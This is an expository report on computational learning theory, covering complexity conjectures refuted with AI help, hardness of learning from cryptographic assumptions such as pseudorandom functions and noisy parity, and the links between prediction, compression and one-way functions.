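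| All-pairs shortest paths | Finding all the distances in a network of n points takes about n³ steps | Refuted |
| Orthogonal Vectors | Finding two vectors with no 1 in the same position takes about n² steps | Open |
| Unique Games | See above | Proved |

According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its algorithm on October 16 and checked the proof in Lean the next day. The company published it on October 26, the same day Anthropic announced its own refutation. Both algorithms work for every fixed clause length, so they refute SETH as well as ETH. In The Standard's interview *Shock, vindication, regret*, Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT who had long publicly doubted ETH, says he "felt vindicated".

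Earlier that month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the conjectures that 3SUM requires about n² steps and all-pairs shortest paths about n³. It presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude, that solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in n^2.9995. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², so the practical gain is negligible. But the main evidence for the old exponents was decades of failed attempts to improve them, and this turned out to be poor evidence.

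None of this affects the theorems about learning and inference above, which depend only on P ≠ NP or RP ≠ NP, but the refutations do change estimates of how long the hard cases take. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, shows that if a proposed answer can be checked in t steps, an answer can be found in 2^(O(t log log t/√log t)) steps. This is rarely useful for induction, because trying every program of s bits takes about 2^s · t steps, which is much less than Strassle's bound if the program is short compared with the data.

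Quite strong lower bounds are still plausible. Brunner and colleagues show that, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm can 3-colour every n-vertex graph in 2^(n^0.99) steps, and they extend their results to randomised algorithms. Pitt and Valiant's reduction turns an n-vertex graph into examples with n variables, so if the randomised version of the hypothesis is true, a proper learner for three-term formulas can't be that fast either.

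### Does attention need quadratic time?

Attention is the step in a transformer, the standard design for language models, that compares every position in a text with every other. For n positions, this takes about n² comparisons. Several papers argued that no algorithm could do much better unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) was false, and SETH has since been refuted.

The argument had two links. One runs from satisfiability to Orthogonal Vectors. Split a formula's variables into two halves and list every assignment to each half. Turn each half-assignment into a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if that half satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, gives the example

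(x1 or y1) and (not x1 or y2) and (x2 or not y1).

Setting x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 gives the vector (1, 0, 0), and setting y1 = 1 and y2 = 0 gives (0, 1, 1). No position has a 1 in both vectors, so each clause is satisfied by at least one of the two half-assignments. With N variables, each list has n vectors, where n is about 2^(N/2), so an algorithm that found such a pair in n^1.9 steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps.

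The other link is from Orthogonal Vectors to attention. It starts by swapping the 0s and 1s in the second list. A vector a in the first list is orthogonal to one of the original vectors in the second exactly when its largest inner product with the swapped vectors equals the number of 1s in a. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows how attention finds that maximum. Attention returns an average of the inner products that gives exponentially more weight to larger ones. If the weighting is steep enough, the average is within 1/2 of the maximum, and rounding gives the exact integer.

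Refuting SETH removes the argument's starting assumption but does not disprove its conclusion. Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* that these reductions go only one way, and that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed up Orthogonal Vectors. The lower bound for attention can therefore start from the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture instead. According to Huang and Chen, that conjecture implies that attention needs nearly quadratic time if the length of its vectors grows with n, however slowly.

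That conjecture still has some independent support. Chukhin proves a version of it outright for constant-depth circuits, a restricted kind of computation. Zhou derives a version for longer vectors from a new hypothesis about formulas whose clauses lengthen slowly as variables are added. Brunner and colleagues note that a relative of SETH with no limit on clause length is still open, and the splitting argument applies to it too. But the conjecture also rests on a long history of failed attempts, as the 3SUM hypothesis did, so it deserves less confidence than it had before October.

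Attention has faster algorithms if the length of the vectors is fixed. Huang and Chen's algorithm takes roughly n^(4/3) steps for vectors of 4 or 5 numbers, but the exponent rises to about 1.97 for vectors of 128 numbers. At that length, it saves about a third of the comparisons on a text of a million tokens, but extra factors would probably cancel the gain. Attention runs in polynomial time with or without these algorithms, so the dispute over its speed doesn't affect whether the task is tractable.

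### How close is P versus NP?

Eurasia Review reported on December 3, 2026 that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists P versus NP as unsolved. A proof that P ≠ NP would establish the hardness results above for deterministic algorithms, but the results for randomised learners would still depend on RP ≠ NP.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, have raised expectations for P ≠ NP itself. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away. One way to prove it would be to show that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than every power of n. For about 50 years, nobody could even show that one needs more than a constant times n gates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir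 and Ryan Williams noticed an argument for such a bound in a long OpenAI preprint of November 2026 on matrix multiplication. By their analysis, checking a list for duplicates needs at least n · (log n)^a gates, for some constant a > 0. Specialists have yet to confirm this part of the proof, which the preprint's Lean version doesn't fully cover. Even if it holds, the bound is far smaller than the one needed to prove P ≠ NP this way.

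### Typical data

Like every worst-case result, Pitt and Valiant's theorem implies only that every fast proper learner fails on the data from some graphs, and those graphs could be very rare.

Noga Alon and Nabil Kahale showed in the 1990s that 3-colouring can be much easier on typical graphs than in the worst case. Suppose someone secretly colours the vertices with three colours, in equal numbers, and then joins differently coloured pairs at random. If the average number of neighbours per vertex exceeds a certain constant, their polynomial-time algorithm almost always finds a valid 3-colouring. Pitt and Valiant's reduction turns each of these graphs into a learning problem of the kind that is NP-hard in general, and the colouring gives a three-term formula that fits the data. Proving that learners fail on typical data would require a process that reliably generates hard examples, and NP-hardness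 doesn't provide one.

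## Cryptographic theorems: what no efficient learner can learn

Cryptography depends on generating hard problems reliably, because a code is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to break. Learning theorists can turn these problems into training data. The resulting theorems need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, usually that one-way functions exist, but they cover improper learners and typical targets, which the NP-hardness theorems do not.

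### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function family contains one function f_u for each n-bit key u. Each function maps n-bit inputs to 0 or 1, and anyone who has the key can compute it quickly. No polynomial-time program without the key can distinguish f_u, for a random key u, from a truly random function, whose values are independent coin tosses, even if the program can query the function on any inputs it chooses.

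Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali built families of pseudorandom functions in the 1980s from a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. The key is the first seed. For each bit of the input, the generator runs on the current seed, and the left half of its output becomes the next seed if the bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. The first bit of the last seed is the function's value. A 256-bit input has 2^256 possible paths, but following any one takes only 256 runs of the generator. Any one-way function yields such a generator, and therefore a pseudorandom function.

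If pseudorandom functions exist, no polynomial-time learner can predict all small circuits even slightly better than chance. To prove this, suppose some fast learner studies random labelled examples of f_u and then predicts the labels of new inputs correctly 51% of the time. Someone with a black box that contains either f_u or a truly random function could then do the following:

1. Choose random inputs, ask the box for their values, and give the results to the learner as labelled examples.
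2. Choose a new random input and get the learner's prediction for it.
3. Ask the box for the value of that input and check whether the prediction matches.

If the box contains f_u, the prediction matches 51% of the time. If it contains a truly random function, the new value is a fresh coin toss, so the prediction matches 50% of the time. (With 256-bit inputs and a million examples, the chance that the learner has already seen the new input is about 10^−71.) Over 40,000 new inputs, the expected number of matches is 20,400 for f_u and 20,000 for a random function, a gap of four standard deviations. The learner would therefore provide a fast test for telling f_u from a random function, which by definition does not exist.

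The obstacle is computing time rather than lack of data. With 256-bit keys, by the standard sample bound, about 3,600 examples are enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence if the learner has time to try every key.

The proof uses only the learner's predictions, so the result holds for any form of hypothesis. The key is random, so the learner fails on typical functions in the family. The inputs are random too, so the result doesn't depend on a strange distribution. Letting the learner choose which inputs to have labelled wouldn't help it either, because the tester could pass those inputs on to the box.

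Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, points out that Valiant had already noted this consequence in his 1984 paper on PAC learning. Goldberg and colleagues give a current version. They define five "learning paradises", each with a weaker kind of universal learner than the one before. In the weakest, the learner only has to beat guessing by a small margin, on average over targets and inputs that both come from samplable distributions. Even that would break every one-way function, so secure cryptography rules out all five. (Conversely, if one-way functions don't exist, this weakest kind of learning is possible.)

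### Learning to decrypt

Small circuits are a very broad class. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant used public-key encryption to prove that several simpler classes are also hard to learn.

In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make her own training data by encrypting messages of her choice and using the encrypted versions as inputs and the originals as labels. If an efficient algorithm could learn the decryption rule from these examples, she could use it to read other people's messages.

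One version of the RSA system encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. With the toy primes 5 and 11, N is 55, and 7 becomes 13 because 343 = 6 × 55 + 13. Someone who knows the primes can work out that raising 13 to the 27th power, modulo 55, gives 7 again. For large primes, nobody knows a fast way to decrypt on an ordinary computer without knowing the primes.

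Computing a large power seems to require a deep circuit, so Kearns and Valiant included the ciphertext's repeated squares in the input. In the toy example, the input would contain 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31, each the square of the one before it modulo 55. Decryption then only has to multiply 13, 4, 36 and 31 modulo 55, since the exponent 27 is 1 + 2 + 8 + 16. The eavesdropper can compute the squares herself, so the longer input doesn't help her.

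A Boolean formula of polynomial size can now compute the decryption rule. Servedio explains that, under this assumption or similar ones about factoring, no tractable learner exists for such formulas. The same is true of finite automata, which read their input once with limited memory, and of shallow circuits of majority gates, which resemble neural networks.

Shor's quantum algorithm would break these systems. In 2009 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov therefore used encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest step between two points of a lattice seems hard even for quantum computers. The functions to be learned accept a point if it lies on the right side of each of n^c flat boundaries, for any fixed c above 0. These functions are a special kind of two-layer threshold network, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes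 that the theorem also applies to learners that don't output a network.

### Parity with noise

A parity rule gives a string of bits the label 1 if an odd number of the positions in a hidden set contain a 1. Suppose a learner sees that 110, 011 and 001 all have label 1. The third example shows that position 3 is in the set. The second then shows that position 2 isn't, and the first shows that position 1 is.

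Each example is a linear equation, so about n random examples determine the rule. Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to remove unknowns, solves them in about n³ steps, but only if the labels are right. The table shows what happens with 500 positions when each label is wrong with a fixed probability.

| Noise rate | Chance that 500 labels are all right | Chance that the sum of 16 labels is right |
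|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 86% |
| 10% | about 10^−23 | 51.4% |
| 25% | about 3 × 10^−63 | 50.0008% |

At 1% noise, the learner can solve one batch of 500 examples after another, testing each answer on further data, and will find a batch with no errors after about 150 tries. At 10% noise it would need about 10^23 tries, even though roughly 1,000 examples contain enough information to identify the rule.

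The last column follows from a formula in Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. At noise rate η, the sum of s labels modulo 2 is right with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2. Gaussian elimination with 500 unknowns typically adds about 250 equations together, so at 10% noise the probability that the result is right exceeds 1/2 by only about 3 × 10^−25.

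Their algorithm, published in 2000, adds far fewer examples together. It splits the 500 positions into five blocks of 100 and groups the examples that share the same last block. In each group, it picks one example and adds it to the others, so all the results end in 100 zeros. After three more rounds, only the first block can contain 1s, and each remaining example is the sum of 16 originals. With about 2^100 of these, one will probably have a single 1, in position 1. Its label shows, with 51.4% reliability, whether position 1 is in the hidden set. The learner repeats this with new data, takes a majority vote, and moves on to the next position.

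One pass takes about 10^30 examples, which is infeasible but far better than testing all 10^150 rules. In general, the algorithm needs 2^(O(n/log n)) steps and about as many examples. In 2005, Vadim Lyubashevsky cut the examples needed to slightly more than n, but his version takes 2^(O(n/log log n)) steps. Kothari, Lin and Manohar write in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) that these are still the best known algorithms after more than 20 years, and that cryptographers commonly assume the problem is hard.

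Noisy parity is a clearer example for induction than an encrypted message because its rule is so simple that 500 bits specify it completely. Solomonoff's mixture would therefore soon predict almost as well as the noise allows.

### Statistical queries

Kearns introduced statistical-query learning in the 1990s to study which algorithms can tolerate noise. A statistical-query learner asks how often a labelled example has some property, and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. An efficient learner may ask only polynomially many questions, and τ can't be smaller than one over a polynomial. Many standard learning algorithms work this way or can be adapted to do so.

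A learner gets almost no information about a parity rule from these questions. Suppose it asks how often the first bit and the label are both 1. The answer is exactly 1/4 for every parity rule except two, those whose hidden set is empty or contains only position 1. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so for any given question, at most 1/(4τ²) rules have a true answer that differs by more than τ from the answer if the labels were coin tosses. If τ is 0.001, that is 250,000 rules out of about 10^150. Someone could therefore answer every question as if the labels were coin tosses, and each answer would eliminate at most 250,000 rules. This argument needs no unproved assumption.

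Parity without noise is nevertheless tractable, because Gaussian elimination works on individual examples. Statistical-query lower bounds can be too pessimistic even with noise. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) notes that the statistical-query bound for noisy parity is exponential in n, although the algorithm of Blum and colleagues is faster. Kothari and colleagues found a similar gap for the sum-of-squares hierarchy, another standard family of algorithms for which theorists prove lower bounds. Their algorithm certifies that no parity rule fits a set of random labels much better than chance. It runs in subexponential time on problems where the usual reading of the sum-of-squares bound predicts exponential time.

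The limit matters for neural networks because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to an average over the data. If that average is only approximate, each step is a statistical query. But the usual bound only shows that every such algorithm fails on some parity rule, so it doesn't explain why networks struggle with one particular rule, such as the parity of all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that gradient descent with small random perturbations fails on any fixed parity rule above a certain size. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

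These results don't cover every way of training a network. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that a network trained on one example at a time can learn parity rules if the starting network is designed for that purpose. Networks can also learn these rules more easily from data that include the intermediate steps of the calculation.

### Small neural networks

Parity is hard for one style of algorithm to learn, but cryptographic assumptions give hardness theorems for small networks that apply to every polynomial-time learner. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) starts from a local generator, in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. For example, each output might add three seed bits and the product of two others, modulo 2. The positions each output uses can be public, but the seed is secret.

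Each training example lists the positions that one output bit depends on, and its label is that bit. A learner that does well can be used to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, because its error on unseen examples will be below 20% if the labels come from the generator and near 50% if they are coin tosses.

The target rule is very simple, because it only looks up five bits of a fixed seed and combines them. It can be written as a DNF formula with 16 terms, one for each five-bit pattern that gives the output 1. As with three-term formulas, an improper learner can learn formulas with any fixed number of terms k in time roughly n^k. But in generators with longer outputs, each output bit depends on more seed bits, so the formula needs more terms. If for every power of the seed length there is a local generator with outputs that long, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNF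 formulas whose number of terms grows with n, however slowly.

Servedio describes a 2016 result by Amit Daniely that covers improper learners, which the NP-hardness theorem about half-spaces and wrong labels does not. If certain random systems of parity equations are hard to refute, no fast learner of any kind can always do noticeably better than chance when some half-space labels nearly all the data correctly.

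Some of these targets use contrived inputs, so several groups have looked for networks that are hard to learn even with Gaussian inputs, where each coordinate independently follows a bell curve. Each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a network's first layer can turn the signs into random bits, and later layers can compute a hard function of those bits. Daniely and Vardi used this method to prove hardness for networks with two hidden layers, with special treatment for numbers too close to zero.

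*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka, 2022) refined the method by assuming that learning with rounding is hard. This problem resembles noisy parity, but it uses remainders modulo a larger number and replaces the random errors with rounding. Since rounding is deterministic, the network's labels can be exactly right.

Even simpler targets are hard to learn when the labels contain a little noise. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) shows this for a single unit that applies a wave-like function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The paper also gives a fast algorithm for exponentially small noise, so an algebraic method again works on nearly exact labels and fails on noisier ones. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness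 result to ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

All four results in the table are for Gaussian inputs and allow the learner to output any fast predictor.

| Year | Target | Labels | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Two hidden layers | Exact | Local generators with long outputs exist |
| 2021 | One periodic unit | Slightly noisy | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
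| 2022 | Two hidden layers | Exact | Learning with rounding is hard |
| 2024 | One hidden layer | Slightly noisy | Worst-case lattice problems are hard |

The lattice assumptions can refer to the worst case because Miklós Ajtai and Oded Regev proved that, for certain lattice problems, an algorithm that solves random instances would also solve the hardest ones. But those problems are probably not NP-hard, so the proofs don't show that P ≠ NP is enough for cryptography.

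Researchers have since extended the list of hard targets. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) uses local generators to show that no fast learner can beat guessing on every regular expression (a pattern used to search text), even when the strings are uniformly random. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers a single threshold unit that repeatedly reads its own earlier outputs. It proves, assuming only that one-way functions exist, that no fast learner can learn all such units from their final answers.

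### How safe are the assumptions?

Some assumptions in this field have failed quickly. In 2014 Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz derived several hardness results from a new assumption about random constraint problems. Within about a year, other researchers found an algorithm that refuted it. Servedio notes that later work derived similar hardness results from assumptions that have held up better.

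AI systems are now testing cryptographic assumptions too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on the proposed signature scheme HAWK and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

On November 30 the company released four papers on lattice cryptography. One gives a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods on structured lattices when the keys are enormous. Structured lattices have extra regularities that make encryption faster. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company says the other three papers raise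 its confidence in unstructured lattices. The learning theorems above use unstructured lattices, so the new attack doesn't weaken them.

The basic theorem about small circuits rests on a weaker assumption than any of these special cases. It requires only that some secure one-way function exists, and breaking a particular cipher or lattice problem wouldn't disprove that.

### Do natural problems contain such targets?

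The success of neural networks at recognising faces and translating languages doesn't contradict the theorems. Goldberg and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that practical learning methods can learn unrestricted circuits or break standard cryptography. The results for small networks also concern specially built weights. They show that no fast method can learn every network of a given size, but leave open whether the networks that describe real data are among the hard ones. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) similarly distinguishes hard problems in general, which are easy to construct using cryptography, from the natural ones that learning theory is about.

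One reason to think natural targets are easier to learn is that partial knowledge of them usually improves prediction. Someone who knows a few of the words that mark a message as spam can do better than guessing. But someone who has found 19 of the 20 positions in a parity rule still predicts no better than chance on random inputs. Cryptographers try to remove every such partial clue, and they often fail. *TAPAS* (2025) describes neural networks that train on millions of samples of learning with errors, the noisy problem behind much of lattice cryptography. If a network predicts better than chance, it has picked up information about the secret. Under certain conditions these networks match or beat older attacks, though they have mostly succeeded on secrets that are small or contain many zeros.

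Some very simple classes contain hard targets, so the usual explanations of why data are easy to learn are not enough. One common explanation is that natural data lie near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) proves that learning can still be cryptographically hard on such surfaces even when their curvature is limited, but becomes tractable when their volume is also restricted. Some real data are also hard by design. Internet traffic, for example, includes encrypted messages, which a model trained on it won't learn to decrypt.

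The success of neural networks is weaker evidence about this than it seems, because hard targets are difficult to notice. No efficient learner can distinguish the labels of a pseudorandom function from coin tosses. If part of the variation in weather or share prices came from such a function, forecasters would treat it as noise, and no efficient analysis could show from the data alone that they were wrong.

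## Theorems that tie prediction to compression and cryptography

If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time learner can learn every efficiently computable rule. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin argued for the converse, that if one-way functions don't exist, a fast program can predict the output of any fast process. Theorists have since linked both prediction and cryptography to a third task, estimating the length of a string's shortest description. Together, these results nearly settle when a polynomial-time version of Solomonoff induction is possible.

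### Predicting by inverting

Suppose a fast program M tosses coins and prints a string. An observer who has seen the beginning of the string wants to continue it with the same probabilities as M. According to *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020), Impagliazzo and Levin showed that fast programs can do this for every M if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

The beginning of M's output is an easily computed function of its coin tosses. If every easily computed function is also easy to invert, a fast program can find coin tosses that make M print what the observer has seen. It can then run M on those tosses to predict what comes next.

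The prediction depends on which tosses the inverter finds. Suppose four sequences of tosses produce the observed beginning, and three of them lead to a 1. The correct probability of a 1 is 75%, but an inverter that always found the fourth sequence would always predict a 0. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had already solved this problem in 1989. They proved that if fast programs can invert every easily computed function, fast programs can also choose almost evenly among all the inputs that produce a given output.

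Conversely, an extrapolator that worked for every M would break every pseudorandom generator, because a long enough segment of a generator's output almost always determines the rest.

Here the observer knows M, but in induction the source is unknown. As in Solomonoff's theory, we can let M be a universal computer that reads random bits, so that the first few act as a randomly chosen program. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023), Hirahara and Nanashima credit Impagliazzo and Levin with the high-level ideas but note that that pair gave no formal statements.

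### Compressibility and one-way functions

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t, is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every fast algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough. The result holds for every polynomial time limit t that is at least slightly larger than n. One-way functions are enough for private-key encryption and digital signatures, so whether these are possible depends on how hard it is to compute how far a string can be compressed under a time limit.

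The required hardness is very mild. A program that always answers 1,000 is within 20 bits of the right answer on all but about one in a million 1,000-bit strings, because few strings have short programs. According to Liu and Pass, a fast algorithm only slightly more reliable than this program could break one-way functions.

The construction of a one-way function from the hardness of K^t uses a function f that takes a length l and a string of random bits. It runs the first l bits as a program for t steps, then outputs l and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert f could compute K^t(z) by searching for an input that f maps to (1, z), then (2, z), and so on. The first length that works is K^t(z).

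An inverter only has to work on typical outputs of f, while the algorithm for K^t has to work on typical random strings. The inverter is still good enough because f doesn't make any string much rarer than coin tosses do. Every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits, for some constant c, so f outputs the string together with the length of its shortest program with probability at least 2^(−n−c)/(n + c), compared with 2^(−n) for coin tosses producing the string. An inverter that fails on far fewer than one in n of f's outputs therefore fails on few random strings. This shows only that f is hard to invert on a modest fraction of outputs, but Andrew Yao proved that any such function can be converted into a fully one-way function.

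The converse starts from the fact that a pseudorandom string has a short, fast program and a random string almost never does. An algorithm that always computed K^t correctly would therefore distinguish the two. But an algorithm allowed a few mistakes could make them all on pseudorandom strings. A generator that expands 256 bits to a million can output only a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings, so the algorithm could get every one of those outputs wrong and barely raise its error rate.

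Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and loses almost none of its randomness. If it adds 20 bits and never gives the same output twice, its outputs make up about one in a million strings of their length. An algorithm that errs on far fewer strings than that must be right about most of them. (The stretch also has to exceed the length of the generator's code, but that length is fixed, and the stretch grows with log n.)

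### Turning predictors into compressors and back

The link between prediction and compression is older and does not depend on cryptography. Arithmetic coding turns any next-symbol predictor into a compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each symbol, it splits the current interval in proportion to the predicted probabilities and keeps the part assigned to that symbol. If the predictor always gives 0 a probability of 75%, a 0 keeps the left three quarters and a 1 keeps the right quarter, so the string 001 leaves the interval from 0.4219 to 0.5625. The encoder sends the binary digits 0111, which identify a smaller interval inside it, and a decoder with the same predictor repeats the splits to recover the string. The code is at most about two bits longer than the predictor's total log loss on the whole string.

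A compressor can also serve as a predictor. Each possible next symbol gets a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the size in bits of the compressed data with that symbol appended. If the data compress to 1,003 bits with a 0 appended and 1,001 bits with a 1 appended, the 1 gets four times the weight of the 0, which normalizes to a probability of 80%.

Limits on computation time break this correspondence in several ways. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of a pseudorandom string followed by its seed, which a fast program can generate but no fast program can predict bit by bit. Long continuations cause another problem, because there are too many to compress one at a time.

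Subtracting description lengths can also mislead. Let x be the product of two random 1,000-digit primes, and let y be the pair of primes. The shortest fast program for x probably contains the primes, so describing x and y together takes barely more bits than describing x alone. Subtracting the two lengths therefore implies that y adds almost no information once x is known. But if factoring is hard, no fast program can compute y from x without substantial extra information. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas with the general result that one-way functions make time-bounded information asymmetric in this way.

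Compression is hard under the same condition as prediction. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if, for some samplable distribution, no fast program can usually compress a string almost to its Kolmogorov complexity. The proof combines two earlier results: without one-way functions, fast programs can usually estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of such strings, and a good estimate makes it possible to compress a string to about that length. Decompressing the string may take far longer than compressing it, because ordinary Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on running time.

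### Heuristica, Pessiland and the cryptographic world

Three of Impagliazzo's possible worlds are relevant here. In Heuristica, NP problems are hard only in the worst case. In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard on typical inputs, but one-way functions don't exist. The third is a cryptographic world, where one-way functions exist.

In a cryptographic world, one-way functions let people generate hard problems together with their answers, for example by multiplying two primes. In Pessiland, people can generate problems that nobody can solve, including themselves, so the problems are useless for cryptography. Pessiland turns out to be good for learning, although Hirahara and Nanashima note that theorists regard it as the worst of the five worlds because it seems to offer neither good algorithms nor cryptography.

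### Five kinds of general learner

Goldberg and colleagues' five learning paradises are goals for a polynomial-time learner, and the table lists them from strongest to weakest. In each, "fast" means polynomial time, and the learner may take longer than the source.

| Goal | The learner receives | It must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The beginning of a sequence from an unknown fast program | The next block, with nearly the right probabilities at most positions |
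| Distribution learning | Independent samples from an unknown fast program | A program that generates new samples with nearly the same probabilities |
| Agnostic learning | Labelled examples from an unknown fast program, possibly with noisy labels | A rule nearly as accurate as the best circuit of a given size |
| PAC learning | Labelled examples of an unknown small circuit, and labels for any inputs it asks about | A rule that is nearly always right |
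| Heuristic learning | Labelled examples of a small circuit that a fast program chose at random | Predictions slightly better than guessing, averaged over circuits and inputs |

A learner that achieves one goal yields a learner for the next.

An extrapolator can learn distributions because a list of independent samples is a sequence, and the next sample has the same distribution regardless of the earlier ones. The learner can therefore store a list of samples inside the extrapolator and use it to generate any number of new ones.

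The step from distribution learning to agnostic learning is harder, because a program that can generate labelled examples may not be able to label a given input. For example, anyone can multiply two primes and label the product with the last digit of the smaller one, but labelling someone else's product seems to require factoring it. The agnostic learner therefore needs an inverter, which finds coin tosses that make the generating program produce the given input and then reads off the label. A universal distribution learner would break every pseudorandom function, so if one exists, one-way functions don't, and the inverter must exist. The agnostic learner runs the inverter many times and takes a majority vote of the labels.

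Agnostic learning immediately gives PAC learning, since the best circuit makes no errors when the labels come from a circuit.

The proof of the last implication again uses cryptography, because a PAC learner may ask for labels, which a heuristic learner is not allowed to do. A PAC learner would break every pseudorandom function, and therefore every pseudorandom generator. One candidate generator uses its seed to choose a circuit and some inputs, then outputs the inputs and their labels. Because a PAC learner would break this generator too, some fast test must distinguish the labels from random bits.

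Yao showed in 1982 how to turn such a test into a predictor. If the real labels are replaced with coin tosses one at a time, the test's chance of outputting "real" has changed noticeably by the end, so it must change a little at each replacement on average. The test's output therefore depends on whether individual labels are right. If the test's advantage is 10 percentage points over 1,000 labels, the resulting predictor is right at least 50.005% of the time. That is enough for heuristic learning, a setting in which Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 1993 that universal weak prediction can be strengthened to high accuracy.

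Secure cryptography rules out all five goals, because each implies heuristic learning, which would break pseudorandom functions by the argument in the previous section. The first four are impossible even under the weaker assumption that auxiliary-input one-way functions exist. These functions come with a public string, and each fast inverter only has to fail for infinitely many choices of it. Giving a learner the code that generates its labelled examples wouldn't help much. Goldberg and colleagues show that a fast learner with this code can always get close to the best possible accuracy if and only if no auxiliary-input one-way functions exist.

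In Heuristica, all five goals are achievable. The proof assumes that NP problems are easy on typical inputs and derives a fast algorithm that estimates K^t on every input. Such an algorithm makes extrapolation possible, and the other four goals follow. In Pessiland, heuristic learning is possible, but nobody knows whether the other four goals are achievable.

### Solomonoff induction with a time limit

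The step from estimating K^t to extrapolation is a polynomial-time counterpart of Solomonoff's theory. Hirahara and Nanashima prove this step in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, presented in 2026, and Goldberg and colleagues explain a simpler version of the proof.

The time-bounded universal distribution, Q^t, gives each string x the probability that a universal computer prints x within t steps when it reads random bits. A predictor that uses this distribution has log loss q^t(x) = log2(1/Q^t(x)). If a source's program has s bits and t is somewhat larger than the source's running time, Q^t gives every string at least 2^(−O(s)) times the probability the source gives it. By this dominance, the total excess loss is still at most O(s) bits.

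The difficulty is to compute the predictions. *Learning with Simulators*, which the report turns to next, avoids calculating the probabilities of strings by drawing samples instead, and Hirahara and Nanashima do the same. But their samples have to continue the data seen so far. The time this takes depends on the data's computational depth,

cd^t(x) = q^t(x) − K(x),

which is roughly the number of extra bits that the time limit adds to the description of x.

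| String of a million bits | K | q^t | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | Tiny | Tiny | Small |
| Coin tosses | About a million | About a million | Small |
| Output of a pseudorandom generator | A few thousand | A few thousand | Small |
| Answers to a million colouring problems from a simple list | Small | Perhaps nearly a million | Perhaps very large |

A deep string contains the results of a long computation that nobody knows how to shorten. A pseudorandom string isn't deep, because a short program prints it quickly, even though that program is hard to find.

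### Why the whole past is too much

If one-way functions don't exist, a fast program can invert the universal computer on typical outputs, but it may fail on rare ones. Suppose it fails on strings with total probability 2^(−20). A slow program can compute which strings these are, so each has a description about 20 bits shorter than under q^t. The fast program therefore fails only on strings with a depth of around 20 or more. To handle strings of depth d, it must reduce its failure rate below about 2^(−d), which takes time that grows like a power of 2^d.

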